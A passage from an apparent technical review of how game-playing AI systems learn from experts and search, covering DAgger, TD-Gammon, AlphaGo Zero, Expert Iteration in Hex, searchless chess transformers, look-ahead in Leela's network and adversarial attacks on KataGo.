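Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the student act while the expert labels the right choice in each situation the student reaches. The student then retrains on all the labels collected, and the process repeats. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss, the student's extra loss now grows with T instead of T². *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a test in a driving game. A car trained by ordinary imitation left the road three or four times per lap, and more data didn't fix this. DAgger soon brought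 the number close to zero with the same number of examples.

The driving test supports Tesauro's explanation because it kept the same kind of teacher and changed only the situations in which the student received advice. Tesauro's experiment also changed the training signal, from an expert's choices to the results of games, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. DAgger helps the student keep up with the expert by teaching it to do what the expert would do, whereas the results of games can also reveal the expert's mistakes.

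According to more recent theory, the T² bound is a useful guide only in some settings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors appear to compound less when actions are discrete, as in backgammon, and work from 2024 shows that changing the training penalty may remove the harmful dependence on episode length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, errors can grow exponentially with T, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

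### Pollack and Blair's objection

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD-Gammon's success was due less to TD(λ) than to backgammon itself. They trained a similar network, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, by hill-climbing. They started with a champion whose weights were all zero and made each challenger by adding small random changes to the current champion's weights. The two then played pairs of games in which they swapped sides and used the same dice rolls. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The required score rose later in training.

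After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player they evolved won about 45%. They believed this roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks and concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but was not essential.

They credited features of the game that suit self-play. A chess program that plays itself can settle into a narrow style or steer towards draws, and so never discover its weaknesses. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep producing new positions. The result also stays uncertain for a long time. In games their champion played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides could still hit or block each other. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, so the program could nearly always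 learn something from it.

A further experiment supported the role of self-play. When the champion and challenger both played a fixed opponent instead of each other, learning was slow if that opponent was too strong and tapered off once it was too weak. Using the current champion as the opponent worked better than using any of the fixed opponents, because the opponent improved along with the player.

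In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro replied by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval for the first time. The networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The network with 20 hidden units is the fairest comparison with the hill-climbers, which won 40 to 45% of their games against Pubeval. Tesauro estimated that the gap corresponded to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

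Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs, like Samuel's formula. Pubeval also used weighted sums, so a network that made good use of its hidden units should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving, and a network with such small weights behaves almost like a weighted sum. TD-Gammon had also started by learning simple rules of this kind, but it later learned how the value of a piece depends on the rest of the board.

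Tesauro's figures refute the claim that hill-climbing and temporal-difference (TD) learning reached similar strength. Because backgammon suits self-play, even hill-climbing produced competent players, but they lost to Pubeval, a program trained on expert examples. The TD networks, which used a better learning rule, beat Pubeval.

Pollack and Blair's point about the game still holds, and Tesauro had already made much of the same point in 1995. He argued that the dice forced the network to explore, helped ensure that even random games end, and made the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected games without dice to need some other source of variety, such as random starting positions or moves chosen partly by chance. Go has no dice, and AlphaGo Zero later learned it through self-play combined with search.

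## AlphaGo Zero: training on the results of search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot search far ahead without a good way to choose which moves to examine.

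AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go starting from random play, without any human examples. Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that the program "becomes its own teacher". The student is a neural network that evaluates a position in a single step, and the teacher is a slower search that uses the same network. Samuel's checkers program had a similar arrangement, but AlphaGo Zero's network also learns its own features and copies the search's choice of moves. It learns to evaluate positions from the results of finished games, as TD-Gammon did.

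### One round of training

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a Go position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). Its weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

*Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs to find better moves. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest total of

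Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it. N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves from s. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that followed the move, or zero if no simulation has taken it. The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant c, for moves with a high network probability that few simulations have taken.

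When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and the network evaluates it. The search then updates the average evaluation for each move on the path to that position. Minimax, the method in Samuel's program, scores a move by the opponent's best reply, while this search averages over many replies. The average becomes more realistic as the search continues, because more and more simulations follow the strongest replies.

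Suppose there are three candidate moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations, so that √N(s) = 10.

| Move | Network's probability P | Simulations N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A received most of the early simulations because the network gave it the highest probability. But the positions after B have turned out better, so the next simulation takes B. As B's count grows, its bonus shrinks, and the search occasionally returns to A and C.

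Suppose that after 1,600 simulations the counts are 112 for A, 1,480 for B and 8 for C. The search turns them into probabilities with the formula

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ), summed over all moves b.

With τ = 1, these are each move's share of the simulations: 7% for A, 92.5% for B and 0.5% for C. A smaller τ favours the leading move more strongly, so with τ = 0.5, B would get over 99%. In training, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, which kept the games varied, and then nearly always played the move with the most simulations.

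The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner. It stores each position with the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k × (sum of the squared weights),

where v and p are the network's value and probabilities. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second is the cross-entropy penalty from imitation learning, with the search as the teacher. The third, where k was 0.0001, discourages large weights and so helps to prevent overfitting.

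In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.16 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.28 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network had valued the position at 0.10 and the player won, the first term would be 0.9² = 0.81. Training raises the network's probability for B and its value for the position. The next time a similar position comes up, the search favours B from the start and can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after it. A better network therefore improves the search, which gives the network better moves to copy.

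AlphaGo Zero generated 25,000 games at a time. A new network replaced the one generating the games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. The first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. A second, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million.

### When search improves the network and when it fails

The network can favour a move even though a strong reply defeats it. A search can try that reply, evaluate the resulting position and lower the move's average value. It also combines many evaluations, so some of the network's errors cancel out. Near the end of a game, simulations can reach finished positions, which can be scored exactly under the rules. The results of whole games also add information from outside the network, because they show which side won when both used search.

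But the search may never try a good move if the network gives it too low a probability. If that probability is 0.001 and c = 1, the bonus for the untried move is only 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 after 1,600 simulations, far below the total for B in the example. AlphaGo Zero reduced this problem in training by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. If the noise gave this move 0.4, its probability would rise to about 0.1, and its bonus would reach 0.4 after only 16 simulations. The search could then try the move and find that it was good, and the network could learn to give it a higher probability.

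More simulations may not help if the network makes the same mistake throughout a branch of the tree. If it evaluates a doomed group of stones as safe in every position the search reaches, the average of those evaluations will be wrong too. The search can correct the mistake only if it reaches the point where the group's capture becomes obvious. In theory, Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but no program can run enough of them to guarantee perfect play in Go.

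A network may learn the wrong things even from good search results. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes with AlphaZero, a later version of the method that also plays chess and other games. In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. In both games, many lines of play lead to a relatively small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks evaluated late positions more accurately but did worse on early positions, which mattered more for winning.

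### Human examples, search results and extra search

The original AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, began by imitating human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. The full program combined this network with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate value network.

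The ratings below come from the two papers, which anchored their scales to some of the same players.

| Player | What the move-choosing network learned from | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | Human games | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | Human games | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | Search results | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Search results | Yes | 5,185 |

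AlphaGo Zero's network alone rates about 1,500 points above the network trained on human games, and above even the 2016 program with its search. Some of this improvement came from a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

The network still did not outperform the search that taught it. Search added 2,130 points to its rating, so the network alone has an expected score of about 1 in 200,000 against the network with search under the Elo formula. No match could measure such a small chance directly, so the estimated gap depends on results against players of intermediate strength. The network did outperform its earlier teachers, the first of which were searches guided by random weights.

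To compare human examples with self-play more fairly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. Yet when both played with search, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting its training. Tesauro had found the same pattern in backgammon, where the networks that agreed more often with the expert played worse.

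The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. These figures come from the paper's table of results, although its main text states the opposite. As in Tesauro's experiment, however, the two networks were also trained on different amounts of data.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the leading professional Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually preferred some that were new to professionals. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners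 learn early.

A network that plays better does not always guide search better. In the 2016 work, Silver and colleagues improved the human-trained network through self-play without search, by making the winning side's moves more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while the improved network concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from how the search distributed its simulations across moves, including those that came second or third.

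### Expert Iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same idea independently and called it Expert Iteration. They tested it on a 9 by 9 board in Hex, a game where players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

The first step was ordinary imitation. The teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search with no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each with random moves. One network learned to predict only the search's chosen move, and another learned to match the share of simulations each move received. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training penalized it only slightly for confusing moves with similar shares, so it could become more accurate in positions where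 the choice mattered more.

Anthony and colleagues then used DAgger, in which the expert labels situations that the student itself reaches. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against its teacher, a search with 10,000 simulations. This margin is too small to show that the student was better, but the student had learned to choose moves in one step about as well as the search did.

Next, they used the network to guide the search. The new search won 97% of its games against the old one, although evaluating the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the old search gave it a win rate of only 56%. The stronger search could then teach the next network more than the old search could have, however many positions the old search labelled. Without improving the teacher in this way, Expert Iteration becomes DAgger.

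To compare Expert Iteration with training without search, Anthony and colleagues also trained the same starting network with REINFORCE, the self-play method that AlphaGo had used in 2016. REINFORCE uses only the result of each game, so it gives the same credit to every move the winner made, including the bad ones. Over five runs of each method, Expert Iteration learned faster, produced stronger networks and improved more steadily. Anthony and colleagues suggest that search prevents a network from learning tricks that work only against its current opponent, because search considers several replies to each move. Networks from late in training also clearly beat the searches from early in training that had been their teachers.

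The final program, which searched using a policy and value network, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when each ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. An appendix to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* estimates that AlphaGo Zero's training used about 100,000 times as much computation as this program's.

### How much search training can replace

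If training can transfer the results of search into a network, a program with more training should need less search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and, on the largest board, tested saved versions of the networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

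Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the test-time computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. For example, a program that needed a tree of 150 positions would need only about 10 with ten times as much training. The reduction stops at a tree of one position, since there is no search left to remove.

The rate compares proportional changes in computation, so the absolute amounts can differ greatly. Suppose training takes 10^15 operations and each move takes 10^9. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^15 operations and saves about 9.3 × 10^8 on each move, so it reduces total computation only after about 10 million moves. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a program that many people use, while extra search makes more sense for a single important match.

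Jones had expected to need much less computation at test time than in training, and was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up. Training therefore takes far more computation in total, but its benefits carry over to every later game. The measured rate applies to small Hex boards, on which the best programs already matched perfect play, and may differ in other games.

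### Learning Go without search

TD-Gammon became a strong player without search in training, but backgammon's dice gave its games a variety that Go lacks. Liu and Wang (2026) tested whether a program could also learn Go without search in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. Their program, QZero, uses *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the games it plays and never uses the rules to look ahead.

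QZero's network estimates a value Q for each legal move and gives moves with higher values a higher probability. After each move, training adjusts its value towards

r − V(next position),

where r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and V is the network's estimate of the next position's value to the opponent. V is the average of the opponent's Q values, weighted by the probability of each move, plus a small bonus for keeping several moves in play. The minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. If the next position is worth +2 to the opponent, the move that led to it gets a target of −2.

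As with Samuel's formula, an estimate trained only on other estimates can become consistent without becoming correct. In three attempts to train QZero this way from the start, the network ended up giving every move the same value and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial stage that trained the network directly on the final results of games, and all three attempts with this stage succeeded.

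After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on an online Go platform, again without search. Liu and Wang estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100 and call its performance comparable to AlphaGo's. They give AlphaGo's rating without search as about 2,200, but the tables in the 2016 paper list the policy network alone at 1,517, and every figure near 2,200 in them is for a version that used search. QZero therefore appears to be much stronger than the 2016 network and much weaker than AlphaGo Zero's network, although a rating estimated from games on a public platform is only roughly comparable with the others.

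The result shows that a program can learn Go to a strong amateur level without human examples or search during training. It leaves open whether superhuman play requires search. QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, and it generated its games on a single processor, while AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The Hex experiment remains better evidence that search speeds up learning, because both methods in that experiment started from the same network.

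### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that a very strong Go program can lose to an opponent that plays badly. They trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so the adversary could learn to exploit KataGo's mistakes instead of learning to play well.

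The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million, it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but not enough to make up for the network's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups.

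The adversary itself loses to amateurs. A co-author who is an expert Go player studied its games, learned to use the same strategy without a computer, and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The co-author even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these ring-shaped groups. This soon stopped the original adversary, but the adversary, after further training, won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo that used 4,096 simulations.

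In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was the approach KataGo's developers were already using, continued for longer. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo resisted the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations.

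The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. The new program still lost to attacks on ring-shaped groups, so the inductive bias of convolutional networks was not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely face an opponent who builds such positions, so it may never learn to handle them. Search offers limited protection because the same network evaluates the positions it reaches.

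These results complicate the idea of being better than a teacher. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single rating for each player can predict all three results, because under Elo a player who beats a stronger opponent should also beat a weaker one. A high rating means that a program usually beats the kinds of opponents in the rating pool, and by that measure KataGo is far better than any human player. It does not meet the strictest of Cunningham's standards, which compares a student with whichever person does best on each question. Even an amateur can recognise the danger to a ring of stones that KataGo evaluates as safe.

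## Chess networks that play without search

Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network, so training had given the network only part of the search's strength. Chess researchers have tested how large that part can be by training a network on a strong search program's evaluations and then having it play without search. The network's strength then depends on what it can compute in a single pass from input to output.

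### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, as the teacher in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, using nothing else from the games, and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds about 15.3 billion of Stockfish's move values, which a single copy of the program would have taken about 24 years to compute.

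Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score c to a chance of winning with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c)).

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) becomes 59%, and an advantage of five pawns becomes 86%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the bin for a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest predicted value, without examining the opponent's replies.

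Only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain how well this works on chess puzzles. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on equal numbers of examples, those that learned Stockfish's values finished about 250 Elo points above one that learned only its best move. The best move alone doesn't indicate how good the alternatives were, which may also be why the Hex networks learned more from the search's full distribution of simulations.

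### Whom the student beats

Ruoss and colleagues entered their networks in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. A *policy network* here picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability, while a *value network* evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the position it rates best.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
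|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's value network | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer (the student) | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero's value network | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
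| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |

The student did not outperform its teacher, Stockfish. It was rated 412 points lower, which gives it an expected score of about 9% when the two play. It was much stronger than AlphaZero's networks without search, although they have only a tenth as many parameters. With search, AlphaZero solved almost the same share of puzzles as the student but was rated 171 points higher in games.

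The student's best-known result is a Lichess rating of 2,895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, from 174 games against people. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. The rating isn't directly comparable to Stockfish's Lichess rating of 2,713, which Stockfish earned almost entirely against other programs. Against programs, the student was rated 2,299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the 596-point gap between the student's ratings against people and against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the student more chances to make mistakes. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that the student sacrificed pieces aggressively, and that a single tactical blunder in each game could explain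 most of its losses to programs.

### Objections to the grandmaster claim

One common objection was that the student's strength had been shown only in blitz games. More time would help a human opponent but not the network, which does the same calculation however much time it has. Ruoss and colleagues limited their claim to human opponents on Lichess and acknowledged that people might find weaknesses through repeated play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) write in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that nobody has tested a searchless network at classical time controls, where players have hours, and they prefer to call such networks "master" strength.

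In *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, Goldberg (2024) also points out that the network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect whether that position has occurred before. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so an opponent who knows this could save a lost game by repeating positions. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would cause a third repetition. They acknowledge that the program still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

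The student can also fail to finish a won game. With two rooks against a lone king, nearly every move keeps a certain win, so nearly every move gets the top score and the student may move its rooks around without delivering checkmate. To prevent this, when the student's five best moves all score above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Goldberg objects that the program then does use search. This safeguard applies only after the student has reached an overwhelming position, so it cannot explain how the student got there, but the rating of 2,895 is for the network and the safeguard combined.

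More broadly, Goldberg argues that the network did not learn chess by watching people play. Stockfish can examine roughly 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so the experiment moved the search from playing to training. Ruoss and colleagues largely agree. They wanted to find out whether a network could approximate a search algorithm, and they expected no student trained this way to be much better than its teacher.

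### Evidence of look-ahead inside a network

A network that has learned from search results could choose good moves by recognising familiar patterns, or it could work through future moves in its own layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters works through future moves. This network had learned from an earlier network's searches. At every layer, it has a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares.

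Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

They tested this with *activation patching*. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the strong network changed its choice but the weak one barely reacted. They ran the strong network on both versions, then repeated the original run with the activations of one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered run. If the probability of the right move fell, that square had held information the network needed.

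At layer 10, patching the square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, had the same average effect as lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the immediate move's target, was equivalent to a fall to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the future move's square to the immediate move's square. When they set only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

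They then trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. It was 92% accurate at identifying the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the information came mainly from training.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz found evidence that the network represents several possible lines of play, but also that its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

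### Pattern recognition as an alternative

Pattern recognition could produce some of the same evidence. A network trained on many knight sacrifices followed by a rook checkmate might recognise the whole combination at once. The rook's destination would then be present in its activations and affect its choice of move, even if the network never computed the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues did not find the square of the opponent's move to be comparably important, and their results were weaker when the opponent did not capture on the square the player had just moved to. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles.

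The researchers tried to rule out the simplest patterns as an explanation by choosing alterations that hardly affected the weaker network. Their evidence therefore supports the view that the network makes some use of future moves in difficult positions, but it does not show that the network compares alternatives as a search program does. The evidence also comes only from puzzles the network solved, and the network may rely much more on patterns in ordinary positions.

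Familiar patterns matter when a network plays without search. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Its rating against programs fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539.

Leela's network might have learned to look ahead by imitating the search it learned from, but researchers have also found planning in agents trained without a search algorithm. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites both studies as evidence of learned planning that influences what the network does. It also cites a 2025 study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules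 of thumb instead of a general method, so good performance alone doesn't show how a network reaches its answers.

### Correct moves that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, and found that it sometimes finds the right move but plays another. For each layer, they computed the move the network would have chosen if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Patching and probing on these puzzles gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, so the network still seemed to be looking ahead.

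The discarded moves were mostly sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers put more weight on safety, such as protecting the king. When they adjusted the activations to reduce this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong this way.

These mistakes did not come from the teacher. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its simulations on average. The network had apparently learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to unusual positions where it fails. The late layers also supply much of the network's strength, so removing them would not help. Moves taken from layer 11 rated 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

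### How much search fits in one pass

A single pass has a fixed number of steps, while a search can continue for as long as a position requires. Checkmate puzzles show the effect of this limit. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4, a later and stronger Leela network, on positions with a forced checkmate, allowing it one pass per move.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved by BT4 without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
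| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles also give the network more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the decline. After the right first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four, which it solves about 77% of the time. If the two sets of puzzles are comparable, it finds that first move only about 75% of the time (0.580 / 0.772).

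More layers might allow a longer calculation. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths and found that puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. But they kept the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper networks had narrower layers. Adding layers without narrowing them might still help.

These networks may also be limited because search results are not ideal training targets for playing without search. A network playing without search reaches different positions from those in the search it learned from, the same mismatch that causes an imitator's errors to compound. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained BT4 further through self-play without search. The best version gained only about 17 ± 8 Elo points, and even that may be an overestimate because it was the highest of many results. Training another version directly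 on puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 Elo points, so solving more puzzles does not necessarily make a network a better player.

### Searching again with the distilled network

As in Hex, a student can be weaker than its teacher and still help produce a stronger player. A new search can use the student to evaluate positions, and each evaluation already contains much of what the old search would have found.

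The student must also be fast enough to use in a search. In timing tests by Ruoss and colleagues, their largest transformer took 57 milliseconds to choose a move. Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds, about twice as long, and was rated 559 points higher. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are too slow to do well in computer chess tournaments.

Leela's developers have used distillation to make their networks both stronger and faster. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from z, the final result of the game. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, a developer writing as Cyanogenoid argued for training the value network instead on q, the average value that the search assigns to a position after exploring its continuations. Cyanogenoid compares a search of 800 positions to an *ensemble*, a group of models whose combined prediction is usually better than a single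 model's.

Suppose a player has a good position, to which the search assigns a value q of +0.6, but blunders 40 moves later and loses. The game result z is then −1 for every position that player faced, including the good one. But q depends on the network's own estimates, so training on q alone could reinforce errors in those estimates until the values made no sense. The search may also stop before it reaches a decisive event. Cyanogenoid therefore recommends averaging the two, which gives (0.6 − 1) / 2 = −0.2.

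Cyanogenoid also distilled a 40-block network into a 10-block one, where a block is a group of layers. The small student's error in predicting moves was 1.546, compared with 1.591 for a network of the same size trained without a teacher and 1.496 for the large teacher, so distillation closed about half the gap. A smaller network can also evaluate more positions in the same time, which may more than make up for its lower accuracy when the program searches. A student the same size as its teacher learned faster but did not end up better.

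The largest documented gain comes from a Leela network with 191 million parameters, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). It learned from a fixed set of games in which a 100-million-parameter network had searched 600 positions per move. Choosing moves from its policy without search, it reached a rating of 2,374. That was 75 points above the largest ChessBench transformer, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. With search, it was over 100 points stronger than Leela with an older convolutional network of similar size. Leela programs using the new design also won three computer chess tournaments in which Stockfish competed, beating it in the final of one. *Chessformer* does not report a match between the network and the 600-position search that taught it, so these results don't measure how far it exceeded its teacher. Part of the gain came from a network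 design better suited to the chessboard.

According to some accounts, Leela's strongest network came from distillation and then got worse when it returned to the reinforcement learning loop. Monroe and colleagues confirm that the network they describe, which Miłosz and colleagues identify as BT4, came from distillation. They do not report the decline, only that the run that produced the training games had levelled off in strength before they collected the games.

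The claim of a decline remains unconfirmed, because evidence from an earlier Leela network, T80, conflicts with it. According to Leela Chess Zero's website, T80 started from a network trained on data from a previous run, T79. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning then made T80 considerably better on the hardest puzzles than T2, a network with the same architecture. The Leela project's preference for distillation also has a simpler explanation. Monroe and colleagues write that generating games is by far the most resource-intensive part of AlphaZero's method, and a new network can be trained on games an earlier one played.

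## A chess model trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the ceiling on imitation in *Transcendence*, also trained chess networks on the games of weak human players, whereas the networks that learned from Stockfish had a teacher stronger than themselves. Two of their three networks became stronger than every player they had learned from, without search or practice games. The gain appeared only when the networks almost always played the move they gave the highest probability.

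### Training below a rating cap

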